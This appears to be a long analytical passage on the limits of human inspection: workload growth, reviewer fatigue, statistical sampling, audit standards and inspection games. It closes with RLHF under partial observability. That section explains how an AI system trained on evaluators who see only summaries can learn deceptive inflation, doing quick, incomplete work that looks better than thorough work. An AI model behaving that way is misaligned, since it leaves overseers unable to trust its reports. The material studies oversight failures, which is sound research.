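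Extra work of one kind can also reduce scrutiny of another. From 2002, a surge of immigration cases reached the US federal appeals courts. Two courts took most of them, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) found that these two courts began to overturn lower courts' decisions less often in ordinary civil appeals, which had nothing to do with immigration. The study does not identify which of the upheld decisions were wrong, but it suggests that an agency planning to automate one type of decision should also consider how the change will affect the reviewers' other work.

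### When the load compounds

These studies cover modest changes in workload. Hiroki Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* examines what happens if the work keeps growing. It starts from the limit introduced earlier, V × L ≤ C, where the load, W = V × L, is the number of items times the time each needs. If the number of items grows by 15% a year and the time per item by 13%, the load grows by about 30% a year (1.15 × 1.13 ≈ 1.30).

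Naito assumes that the load compounds at a yearly rate g, while hiring and training add the same amount of capacity each year, a fraction a of the starting amount:

W(t) = W₀(1 + g)ᵗ

C(t) = C₀(1 + at)

Let s be the starting capacity divided by the starting load. If s is above 1, the inspectors can cope at first. They run out of time at t*, when:

(1 + g)^t* = s(1 + a·t*)

If capacity does not grow at all, this gives t* = ln(s) / ln(1 + g).

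Suppose an office receives 1,000 items a day and each takes six minutes to inspect. Inspecting them all takes 100 hours a day, and the inspectors have 120 hours available. If the load grows by 30% a year, it exceeds their capacity after ln(1.2) / ln(1.3), or 0.69 years, which is about eight months. Doubling the staff delays the shortfall by another 2.6 years, the time a load growing at 30% a year takes to double.

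The office could instead hire steadily. The table assumes that the office adds 12 hours of daily capacity every year, a tenth of what it started with, and that all the growth comes from the number of items.

| Year | Items a day | Hours needed | Hours available | Minutes available per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 120 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 1,300 | 130 | 132 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 1,690 | 169 | 144 | 5.1 |
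| 5 | 3,713 | 371 | 180 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 13,786 | 1,379 | 240 | 1.0 |

Steady hiring delays overload from eight months to about 13. The load rises by 30 hours in the first year and by more than 300 in the tenth, while hiring adds 12 hours of capacity each year. If the office added 120 hours every year, as much as its entire starting capacity, it would still be overloaded in just under ten years, with nearly 11 times its original staff.

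Slowing the growth of the load, unlike adding staff, gains more time for an office that has more spare capacity. If growth fell from 30% to 15% a year, an office with a fixed 120 hours would last 16 months instead of eight, and one with a fixed 240 hours would last 6.3 years instead of 3.3.

The conclusion fails if inspection capacity also compounds. If capacity grew 30% a year, it would keep up with the load indefinitely, and at 25% it would be sufficient for more than four and a half years. Better tools might achieve this without more people. To offset 30% annual growth in items, they would have to cut the time per item by 23% every year. A six-minute inspection would take 4.6 minutes after one year and about 26 seconds after ten. That may be realistic for checking whether an invoice adds up, but it seems less realistic for deciding whether a medical file supports a claim, unless software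 does most of the reading, in which case someone has to check the software.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, allows for this difference between kinds of work. Let m be the share of checking that a machine can do at any volume, and h the share of the remaining work that people have time for. The share of items checked is then:

m + (1 − m)h

If m is 20% and people can check half of the rest (h = 50%), 60% of all items are checked. If the number of items doubles while the staff stays the same, h falls to 25% and the total to 40%. Volume makes no difference if a machine can do all the checking, but a machine checks only what it can test for. The programmers described earlier missed silent defects because the automatic check had passed, and faster checks of the same kind would not have helped them.

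Naito argues that more accurate machines can still produce more faults to catch if volume grows enough. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

Naito calls the model an "uncalibrated hypothesis". Nobody has measured W, C or their growth rates for a real institution and tested the forecast, and the 30% here is only an example. The model also treats capacity as a threshold, whereas the patent and restaurant studies suggest that scrutiny weakens gradually as the time for each inspection shrinks. No load compounds forever. Naito limits the argument to institutions where anyone can submit more work, such as patent offices, courts and journals. The number of claims an insurer receives depends on how many patients it covers and how often they see a doctor, so its load would probably level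 off sooner.

### When accuracy falls with the load

So far we have assumed that inspecting an item takes a fixed time and that the inspector judges equally well all day. If her accuracy falls as she works, an organisation that refers every item to her may let more faults through than one that refers only some.

Suppose 1,000 items contain 100 faults, and software scores each item for risk. The 300 highest-scoring items contain 80 of the faults. An inspector who sees only those 300 catches 90% of their faults, or 72, so 28 get through, including the 20 in items she never saw. If she instead sees all 1,000 in the order they arrive, and tiredness lowers the average share she catches to 60%, she catches 60 faults and 40 get through.

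More generally, let F(n) be the number of faults among the n items she receives, and q(n) the share of those faults she catches, so that she catches F(n) × q(n) faults. Sending her more items helps only if F rises by a larger proportion than q falls. In the example, going from 300 items to 1,000 raises F by a quarter, from 80 to 100, but lowers q by a third.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumed drop in her accuracy and the assumed quality of the software. If her average fell only to 80%, reviewing everything would let 20 faults through, which is better than 28. If the software's scores were useless, 300 items would contain about 30 faults, she would catch 27, and 73 would get through.

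The order of the items matters too. If the inspector reviewed the 300 riskiest items first and then the rest, she would catch the same 72 faults while fresh and a few more when tired. With the same average decline, about 19 faults would get through, fewer than under either of the other arrangements. Reviewing everything did harm in the example because routine items used up her attention before she reached some of the risky ones. An office can sort a day's files before reviewing them, but someone who approves an AI agent's actions as they happen can't do the same because she doesn't know what the agent will do next.

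Researchers have built this decline in accuracy into systems that decide when to consult a person. The usual method, called learning to defer, trains software to answer some items itself and pass the others to an expert, whose accuracy it typically treats as constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called FALCON that tracks how many items the expert has already judged. The software has to weigh the benefit of asking her now against her lower accuracy later. The organisation sets limits on how much of the work she receives.

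FALCON's simulated experts improve briefly as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve. On slides of colon tissue, for example, they start at 80–90% accuracy, peak at 90–100%, and fall towards 60–70% during a session of up to 100 slides. Zhang and colleagues found that FALCON was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, whatever share of the work the expert received. Dividing the work between the machine and the expert also worked better than giving it all to either one.

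Part of that advantage has a different cause from the one in the example above. In FALCON, the expert's answer replaces the machine's. A tired expert who is right 65% of the time lowers accuracy if the machine would have been right 75% of the time, and sorting the slides would not change that. An inspector who can only stop faults that the machine let through does not create this problem unless she also rejects sound items.

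No people took part in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues based the shape of the curve on psychological research and chose ranges for its values. Their simulated expert gets no rest during a session and, when tired, is as likely to misjudge an easy slide as a hard one. Real reviewers may decline less, as the earlier mammogram research suggests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), Turan simulated a person approving a coding agent's actions. Referring every action to the reviewer let through 39–69% of the dangerous ones, depending on the reviewer's capacity, compared with 22–56% when the system referred 64–72% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from people.

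The restaurant data offer a rough comparison with real work. Inspectors cite 3.15% fewer violations with each successive visit in a day, so the sixth visit would still find about 85% of the violations that a fresh inspector would cite. An agency that cut inspections to keep its staff fresh would probably find fewer violations overall. The case for referring fewer items to inspectors is stronger when the items are numerous, quick to judge and mostly harmless.

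### How fast is the volume growing?

Recent figures come mainly from patents and scientific papers. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Such a jump would immediately overload an office with 20% spare capacity, as in the earlier example. But a single month does not establish a trend. Some of these filings may also never reach an examiner, because applicants pay a separate fee to request examination.

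In a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review), authors who adopted AI writing tools increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. These figures describe a one-time increase among adopters, so they should not be used as g in the model, which is yearly growth across all authors. Naito suggests that total volume might grow by 10–27% a year while adoption spreads, but acknowledges that this is unproven. Some fields have grown faster. Mathematicians posted 33.5% more papers on the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

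The number of reviews sometimes keeps up with the number of submissions. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, Gan found that each paper has received about four reviews since 2021, even as submissions have grown. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in their judgements. A short review can still be good, and Gan does not claim to have found the cause of these changes, but a conference that counted only reviews per paper would have missed them. The count may also overstate how much people are reading, since an estimated 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference were written entirely by AI.

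Reviewers miss some faults. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two leading conferences, one on machine learning and one on computer security, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. Looking up a reference is easy, so reviewers probably missed these mainly because they didn't have time to check or didn't think to, rather than because they weren't able to.

### Limits on what comes in

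An institution that cannot expand its reviewing fast enough can restrict what it agrees to review. In October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, a rule that relies on inspection someone else has done. A year later, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which requires no judgement of what a paper contains.

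Patent offices have tried to limit the size of each application. In 2007, the US Patent and Trademark Office adopted a rule limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right (a claim states what the patent would cover). Applicants challenged the rule in court, and the office withdrew it in 2009. The European Patent Office charges extra for every claim after the fifteenth and every page after the thirty-fifth. When it introduced higher claim fees in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

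That response points to a general weakness of such limits. If a journal accepts only two papers a year from each author, the author has a reason to put more into each paper, and AI makes the extra writing easy. L then rises while V stays the same, and the reviewers can still be overloaded. Authors can also evade limits on length by packing the same material into denser text.

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes to limit several features at once. An office would count an application's pages, claims and references and divide each count by the median for past applications. It would then multiply the ratios, treating any ratio below one as one. An application at twice the median on all three would score 8. Applications scoring above a threshold would need something extra from the applicant, while the rest would go straight to a reviewer. The office would also cap its reviewers' total hours.

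As the extra requirement, Naito discusses making a verified person wait at an office for perhaps two hours multiplied by how far the score exceeds the threshold. Software that produces a thousand applications overnight cannot wait in an office. Naito does not recommend this in practice, because it would be hardest on disabled people, people who live far away and people who cannot spare the time, while a rich company could hire others to wait.

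In 100,000 simulated cases, adding the score to a limit on submissions delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. Naito had to guess how well the score would work and how long applicants would take to get around it. If they did so within about six years, the design did no better than hiring, or did worse, in most cases. The simple limit on submissions was more dependable, keeping the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years if the time per item did not grow.

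Capping reviewers' hours protects the quality of each review but limits how much work they can take on. In the earlier example, an office that held its reviewers to 120 hours a day could take on only about a third of the work arriving after five years, and would have to delay the rest or turn it away. Naito argues that this is still an improvement, because people can see and contest an open decision about who has to wait, whereas an institution that rushes its reviews appears from outside to be working normally.

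Whether a queue is better depends on what happens to people while they wait. A patent applicant can keep her original filing date, which protects her against later rivals. A person who needs a benefit to pay this month's rent gains little from a careful decision next year. Courts and many public bodies must also legally decide within a reasonable time, and a court cannot easily limit how many lawsuits a person files.

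An organisation that makes its own decisions can also limit those decisions instead of the requests that lead to them. An insurer with ten doctors, each reading 96 files a day as in the earlier example, could issue at most 960 denials a day and pay every other claim its software flagged. It would pay some claims it could rightly have refused, so the insurer, not its patients, would bear the cost of having too few doctors.

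## What can a limited number of checks establish?

An office that caps its reviewers' hours has to choose which decisions they examine. If it chooses at random, it can learn a lot about hundreds of thousands of unread decisions from a few hundred careful checks.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an inspector draws n decisions at random, judges each one correctly and finds no faults. If a share p of all the decisions were faulty, she would get a clean sample with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. She can rule out, with 95% confidence, any fault rate that would give her a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she cannot rule out is the one at which:

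(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean items | Highest plausible fault rate | The same, if she misses 30% of faults | Hours at five minutes an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 7.1% | 5 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.4% | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.014% | 2,500 |

The total number of decisions hardly affects what a sample can establish, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. Reading all 300,000 of Cigna's denials would take 25,000 hours, but reading 300 would take 25. If all 300 were sound, an inspector could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the denials were wrongful. But there could still be about 3,000 wrongful denials, and she would not know which ones they were.

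She could also miss wrongful denials by chance. If exactly 1% of denials were wrongful, about 1 in 20 random samples of 300 would contain none. If she found one wrongful denial in her 300, her upper bound would rise to about 1.6%.

The third column of the table allows for faults that she looks at and passes. If her miss rate is m, she reports a fault in a randomly drawn item with probability p(1 − m), so the bound on p becomes about:

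3 / (n(1 − m))

With a 30% miss rate, she needs about 430 clean items instead of 300 to bound the fault rate at 1%. To use the formula, she has to know the miss rate, m, and she will underestimate it if she measures it with planted faults that are easier to spot than real ones. If she caught only 8% of faults, as programmers did in Dissanayake and colleagues' hardest task, 300 clean items would only bound the fault rate at 12.5%. A larger sample does not help with a kind of fault she never recognises.

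### How auditors use samples

Financial auditors seldom examine everything in a company's accounts, yet investors and lenders rely on their reports. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If this comparison does not justify accepting some uncertainty, the auditor has to examine everything.

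Auditors limit what they promise accordingly. An auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines this as a high level of assurance, but not an absolute one. One reason it is not absolute, according to IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, is that most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its test of materiality from the US Supreme Court. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

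Before drawing a sample, the auditor sets the tolerable misstatement, which is the amount of error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. She examines every item that could by itself be misstated by more than this amount, and samples the rest. Suppose the tolerable misstatement in a $1 million account is $50,000. She checks every twentieth item out of 1,000 and finds that these 50 items overstate the account by $3,000. She multiplies by 20 and projects a total overstatement of $60,000, which exceeds the tolerable misstatement. A projection of $10,000 would reassure her, but one just under $50,000 would not, because her sample might by chance contain less than its share of the error.

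Auditors also test a company's own controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. This is much like checking whether human reviewers of an algorithmic system do their job. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on such a test might accept a failure rate of 5% or less, while one who has other evidence might accept 10% or more. By the rule of three, a sample with no failures would need about 60 items to support a 5% limit and about 30 to support a 10% limit.

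IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) includes two rules that could be useful for checking algorithmic systems. First, if an auditor cannot check an item in her sample, for instance because the documents are lost, and no other procedure will do, she must count it as an error. Under this rule, an insurer could not improve its results by losing files. Second, she may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made her highly certain that it is not representative. A company that called a wrongful denial an isolated incident would have to meet the same standard.

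The PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, the risk that the sample does not resemble the whole, from nonsampling risk, which includes failing to recognise a misstatement in a document under examination. An auditor who read every document would still face nonsampling risk. Under the current text, good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic, given how often trained people miss rare faults, and an auditor would need to measure her miss rate to know whether the risk was negligible. An amended version of the PCAOB paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.

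In August, the IAASB (2026), which writes international auditing standards, proposed revising three of them, including its standard on audit evidence. It kept to general principles instead of writing rules for particular technologies because it expects those technologies to change too quickly.

Materiality is harder to apply to decisions about people. Investors care mainly about totals, so an auditor can accept small errors that leave the totals roughly right. A wrongful denial of $350 is immaterial to an insurer's accounts, but the patient still has to pay, and it does not help her if the insurer wrongly pays someone else. An auditor can use a sample to support the claim that fewer than 1% of denials are wrongful, but not to promise each patient that hers is correct.

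### When is a check worth its cost?

Once an inspector has estimated how often a system is wrong, she can apply a general form of the earlier calculation about a $5 review of insurance denials. If an item is faulty with probability p, a check finds the fault with probability d, and stopping the fault saves L, then a check that costs k pays for itself if:

p × d × L > k

If the check never misses, it pays whenever p is above k/L.

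*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applied this rule in an experiment on AI reviewers, not people. The reviewer, a Claude model, received short briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. Each brief contained either no errors or one planted error. The reviewer could look up the true figures, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes, or 27 minutes for all nine. They counted an error that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours (600 minutes). A full check would therefore save time on average if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

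When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer roughly followed this arithmetic. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, just above the threshold, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or higher it always checked everything.

Understating the error rate led the reviewer to check too little. Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and errors got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes per brief by checking less but lost 135 minutes to the errors it missed. Because the reviewer was given these values, its behaviour is weak evidence of what a busy official would do.

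An inspector can use the rule of three to decide when it is safe to stop checking. To establish that a system's error rate is below 4.5%, the inspector must check about 67 drafts and find no errors. In Lijo's experiment, the AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which gives an upper bound of 2.1% on its error rate.

An inspector can also check an item for longer or shorter, instead of fully or not at all. Lijo models a worker who has a probability of 1 − e^(−V/κ) of finding a fault within V minutes, where κ is the average time it takes her to find one that is there. A fault costs R minutes to repair if she finds it and c minutes if she does not. She should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later trouble. If she does, the share of items that leave her desk with a fault is:

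κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, this comes to about 0.85%. She should spend about 12 minutes on each item if 10% arrive faulty, and less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases, 0.85% of the items go out with a fault. A better machine saves her time but does not reduce that share until its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point she stops checking. This result depends on the assumed detection curve. With other curves, the share changes somewhat as the machine improves.

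### Choosing where to look

Economists study such choices under the name rational inattention. Christopher Sims, who developed the theory, assumed that people can process only a limited amount of information. In his theory, they choose to learn what most improves their decisions and remain ignorant of things that are not worth the effort of learning.

Suppose an official has time to read one of three files. In each, software has recommended refusing a claim for payment. Refusing a valid claim or paying an invalid one costs the amount of the claim.

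| File | Amount | Chance that refusal is wrong | Best decision without reading | Expected loss without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | 2% | Refuse | $100 |
| B | $100 | 40% | Refuse | $40 |
| C | $500 | 95% | Pay | $25 |

She should read file A, although the software is probably right about it. File C is the most suspicious, but she would pay that claim anyway, and reading it would change her mind only one time in 20.

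The usual version of the theory measures information by how much it reduces her uncertainty, and charges a price λ for each unit. She then chooses how closely to look. If a mistake in either direction costs S, and she looks at all, the share of wrong refusals among those she lets stand is:

1 / (1 + e^(S/λ))

This formula does not include the software's error rate. If S is four times λ, about 1.8% of the refusals she lets stand are wrong, whether the software errs 5% or 10% of the time. If it errs only 1% of the time, she does not check. Sims's theory and Lijo's model start from different accounts of attention, but in both a careful person responds to better software mainly by checking less.

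The theory fits some parts of inspection better than others. It implies that a file with a 2% chance of error takes little attention to check, because the official is already nearly certain about it. In practice, she may need the same five minutes to read it as any other file. The theory also assumes that she knows the chance of error in advance, which the programmers who felt confident about defective code evidently did not. And it fits an official who sensibly decides to skip a file better than a radiologist who looks straight at a gorilla without seeing it, because the radiologist has not made a decision.

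### When the inspected party responds

A software supplier or an insurer may break a rule deliberately, after considering how likely it is to get caught. Suppose a supplier can save $1,000 by skipping a required test before it updates a program. An inspector examines each update with probability a and, if the supplier skipped the test, recognises this with probability d. The supplier then pays a fine F. It does better to run the test if:

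a × d × F ≥ $1,000

If the fine is $10,000 and the inspector has a 70% chance of recognising a skipped test in an update she examines, she must examine at least 14.3% of updates to deter the supplier. If she examined only 10%, the fine would have to be about $14,300. If she recognised only one skipped test in ten, she would have to examine every update with the fine at $10,000.

The inspector has choices to make as well. Suppose an inspection costs her agency $200 and catching a skipped test prevents $5,000 of harm. If the supplier always ran the test, she would have no reason to inspect. If she never inspected, the supplier would have no reason to run it. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Here, both sides have to be unpredictable. The inspector examines 14.3% of updates, which makes the supplier indifferent between running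 the test and skipping it. The supplier skips the test just often enough for inspection to break even:

200 / (0.7 × 5,000) = 5.7%

The supplier skips 5.7% of the tests, which is the threshold from the rule for when a check is worth its cost. If the agency doubled the fine to $20,000, the inspector would examine half as many updates, but the supplier would still skip 5.7% of the tests. To reduce that rate, the agency would have to make inspections cheaper or more accurate, or put a higher value on preventing the harm.

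Heavier fines do reduce violations if the inspector cannot respond by inspecting less. If a law required her to examine a random 15% of updates, the supplier would lose money by skipping any test. But she would then find almost no violations, and a finance ministry might conclude the inspections were a waste of money.

The supplier must also be unable to predict which updates she will examine. If it knew that she examined only major updates, it could skip the tests on minor ones without being caught. Audit standards such as the PCAOB's guard against this by requiring that every item in the sampled population have a chance of being selected.

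Random inspection is much better at catching repeated violations than isolated ones. If an inspector examines 5% of updates and recognises 70% of the skipped tests in them, the inspector has a 3.5% chance of catching any given skipped test. A supplier that skips 20 tests has a 51% chance of being caught at least once, and one that skips 100 has a 97% chance.

### What a sample can leave out

If a single file in 100,000 contains a disastrous fault, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. An inspector would need to examine 95,000 files for a 95% chance. Even a very low fault rate may be unacceptable if the damage is large enough. Suppose an inspector checks a random sample of 30,000 actions by an AI agent and finds no disasters. The inspector can then be 95% confident that the disaster rate is at most about 1 in 10,000. If one disaster would cost $10 million, the expected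 loss could still be as high as $1,000 per action.

Auditors partly avoid this problem by examining all the largest items, which they can identify from the amounts on the invoices. Someone reading a system's log may not be able to tell which of its thousands of entries record the actions that will matter most.

A sample also describes a system only as it was at the time of sampling. A sample from the old version of the Department for Work and Pensions' matching tool could not have revealed the new version's error rate. Suppose an inspector checks 100 items a month and finds no faults for a year. If the system has not changed, her 1,200 clean items put an upper bound of 0.25% on the fault rate. If the supplier updates it every month, only the latest 100 items come from the current version, so the bound rises to 3%. The cases people submit can also change, even if the software does not.

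The rule of three also depends on random selection. Files from patients who appeal are not a random sample of denials, and neither are files a company chooses to show a visitor. Even random samples can mislead if a company draws ten samples of 300 and publishes only the best. If 1% of its decisions were wrong, it would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one sample with no errors.

Some faults leave nothing in the records to sample. The PCAOB gives the example of omitted transactions, which an auditor cannot find by checking the recorded ones. To find sales that a company left out of its accounts, she might start from its shipping documents. Likewise, if hiring software deletes some applications before logging them, an inspector would have to start from a list of people who applied.

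Items whose errors share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent items. Lijo's 140 clean briefs came from 20 sets of company filings, and Lijo calls it generous to count them as independent. If the AI made an error in every brief based on a difficult set of filings and in none based on an easy set, the 140 briefs would provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate would then be about 14% instead of 2.1%, well above the 4.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile.

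### Can a sample characterise software errors?

Symons and Horner calculated that nobody could test every path through a 1,000-line program, and they argue that sampling cannot make up for this. Conventional statistics describes errors with random variables, which in their view do not allow for the "if … then" instructions that determine what a program does next. The usual methods are therefore not guaranteed to apply. On their account, the only general way to learn how errors are distributed in a program would be to test every path.

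They add that the necessary sample would be impossibly large even if the usual methods did apply. They treat each path through a program as a separate dimension, so finding out whether the program's errors follow a normal distribution would take K = a^D tests, where D is the number of paths and a depends on the level of confidence. With a = 100, a program with one path needs 100 tests and a program with two needs 10,000. Their argument concerns programs with at least 100 million paths. They also think a tester would have to compare the members of the sample with one another to verify that it was random.

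These arguments do not rule out a more modest use of sampling. Suppose an agency draws 300 past claims at random, runs them through its program and has an expert work out the right answer to each. If the expert makes no mistakes and agrees with the program every time, the program's error rate on claims like these is below about 1%. Because the claims were drawn at random, this holds however many branches the program contains, and nobody needs to compare the claims with one another.

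Symons and Horner similarly allow that testers may sometimes be able to certify a program for conditions identical to those of the tests. They also cite a 1997 study in which Hatton used a small random sample to learn about errors in software. He examined about 15 scientific programs, each with at least 50,000 lines, and found that their results were reliable to at most one significant digit.

Horner and Symons's claim is stronger under their later definition of "characterise". *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science* (2014) defines it as stating all the necessary and sufficient conditions that describe the distribution of errors. A clean sample of 300 claims falls far short of this. The claims follow at most 300 of the program's 10^30 or so paths, so the agency learns almost nothing about where any remaining errors are. If a new law changed the mix of claims, a path that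 no claim had followed before could become common.

Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepts their main argument but denies that it sets software apart from the rest of science. He compares the impossibility of testing every path to the problem of induction, since no physicist can observe every case that a law covers. He also notes that formal methods prove that a model of a program is correct, but not that the program matches the model. Physicists similarly have to ask whether a model fits the world. Angius's related paper, *The problem of justification of empirical hypotheses in software testing*, treats tests as attempts to falsify the hypothesis that a program meets its specification. On this view, when a program passes a test, the hypothesis has survived an attempt to refute it, as a well-tested scientific theory has.

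According to Horner and Symons, Angius also argued that there are effective methods for characterising software errors, such as static analysis, which looks for errors in code without running it, and model checking, which tests a model of the program against formal requirements. Horner and Symons agree that programmers should use static analysers more. But they point out that these tools cannot take account of values that emerge only when the program runs, and that model checking establishes facts about the model rather than the program.

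Angius seems right that software testers and physicists face the same kind of problem, but it is usually worse for testers. If a metal bar is longer at 30 degrees than at 20, a physicist has good reason to expect an intermediate length at 25. A benefits program could handle claims of $24 and $26 correctly but contain an instruction that rejects every claim for exactly $25. If such claims were rare, testing a random sample of 300 claims would probably not reveal the instruction, while a programmer reading the code might find it in minutes.

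## What happens when a system is trained on what people can see?

People's limits as inspectors can shape a system before anyone uses it, because developers train many AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people act as inspectors by comparing pieces of behaviour, such as two answers to the same question, and saying which they prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes three stages. Developers first train a language model on example answers. They then use people's comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, while keeping it close to the version they started with.

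### What comparisons can identify

Let s be a full record of what a system did and what happened as a result. Its return, G(s), is its total value by the evaluator's own standards. Theorists usually assume that she prefers record s to record s′ with probability:

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β[G(s) − G(s′)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The number β measures how consistently she picks the better record. If β is 1 and she picks s 73% of the time, the return of s is one point higher. With enough comparisons, a researcher can work out the difference between any two returns. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that such comparisons identify the return function up to a constant. Adding the same constant to every return does not change which behaviour is best.

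The proof still holds if random mistakes lead the evaluator to pick the worse record 27% of the time. But it requires her choices to depend on G(s), the value of everything that happened. This requirement is the formal version of full observability in learning from feedback.

### True and apparent return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop this assumption. Their model has four steps:

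1. The system produces a record s with true return G(s).
2. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log or a summary. Different records can produce the same observation.
3. She forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), a probability for each record s′ that might lie behind what she saw.
4. She judges the behaviour by its expected return under that belief.

The record s therefore appears to her to have the return:

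G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all records s′

Developers who assume that the human evaluator saw everything will mistake the apparent return, G_obs, for the true return, G. A policy, π, is the system's rule for choosing actions. Its average true return is J(π), and its average apparent return is J_obs(π). With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

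The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. If E⁺(π) is the average amount by which she overestimates a policy's results and E⁻(π) the average amount by which she underestimates them, then:

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Now let π* be a policy that is truly best but does not look best, and π_obs one that looks best but is not. Lang and colleagues prove that, compared with π*, π_obs must show at least one of two faults:

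- Deceptive inflation: E⁺(π_obs) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π*). The evaluator overestimates the policy more, and it looks better to her.
- Overjustification: E⁻(π_obs) < E⁻(π*) and J(π_obs) < J(π*). The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but its results are worse because the system spends effort on looking good.

By the equation above, E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger for π_obs than for π*, because π_obs has a higher apparent return and a lower true one. This means that either E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the extra error in favour of π_obs must be at least as large as the true return it gives up. Neither version requires the system to intend to deceive anyone.

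### An evaluator who reads only the summary

Suppose a system checks case files, half of which contain a problem, and an evaluator reads only its summary of each check. A thorough check is worth 10 points on a sound file and 6 on a file with a problem, because someone still has to solve the problem, so the average is 8. A quick check is worth 2 points and never finds a problem, so its summary never reports one. The system can also check thoroughly and write a full account of every step, but the extra time lowers the average by 1 point, to 7.

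The evaluator correctly values full accounts and summaries that report a problem. A summary that reports no problem could follow a thorough check or a quick one. A trusting evaluator assumes the check was thorough and values the summary at 10. A sceptical evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance the check was thorough, so she values the summary at 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.

| Way of working | True return | Apparent return, trusting evaluator | Apparent return, sceptical evaluator |
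|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough check, short summary | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Quick check, short summary | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Thorough check, full account | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A system trained on the trusting evaluator's feedback learns to do quick checks, which she overestimates by 8 points. This is deceptive inflation, even though every summary is accurate, if incomplete. With the sceptical evaluator's feedback, the system learns to give full accounts of its work. These correct her underestimate of thorough work, but each one loses a point, which is overjustification.

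In this example, the best option is thorough checks with short summaries, but no fixed level of trust makes it look best to the evaluator. It looks better than quick checks only if she puts the chance that the checks were thorough below 50%, and better than full accounts only if she puts that chance above 75%.

The trusting evaluator would be right about a system that always checked thoroughly. She goes wrong because training changes the system but not her belief. Lang and colleagues show that if she knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true average returns would be equal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows that someone who knows an AI assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even if it withholds information. The person becomes less certain, but the probabilities they assign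 are still right on average. An evaluator is unlikely to know the exact policy of a system that is still changing.

### What modelling the evaluator's beliefs can recover

Developers might train a system better if they knew what its evaluators believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes rewarded the wrong movement because they thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the developers had known this, they could have treated the approval as approval of grasping.

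The case files show how far this method can go. The sceptical evaluator's value of 4 for a short summary with no problem is a weighted average of two unknowns, the value x of a thorough check on a sound file and the value y of a quick check:

0.25x + 0.75y = 4

The true values, x = 10 and y = 2, fit this equation, but so do x = 1 and y = 5, which would make quick checks better. Her other judgements show which pair is right. She values a full account at 5 and a short summary at 6 when a file has a problem, so the full account lowers the value by 1 point. She values a full account of a sound file at 9. If the full account lowers the value by the same amount there, x is 10 and y must be 2.

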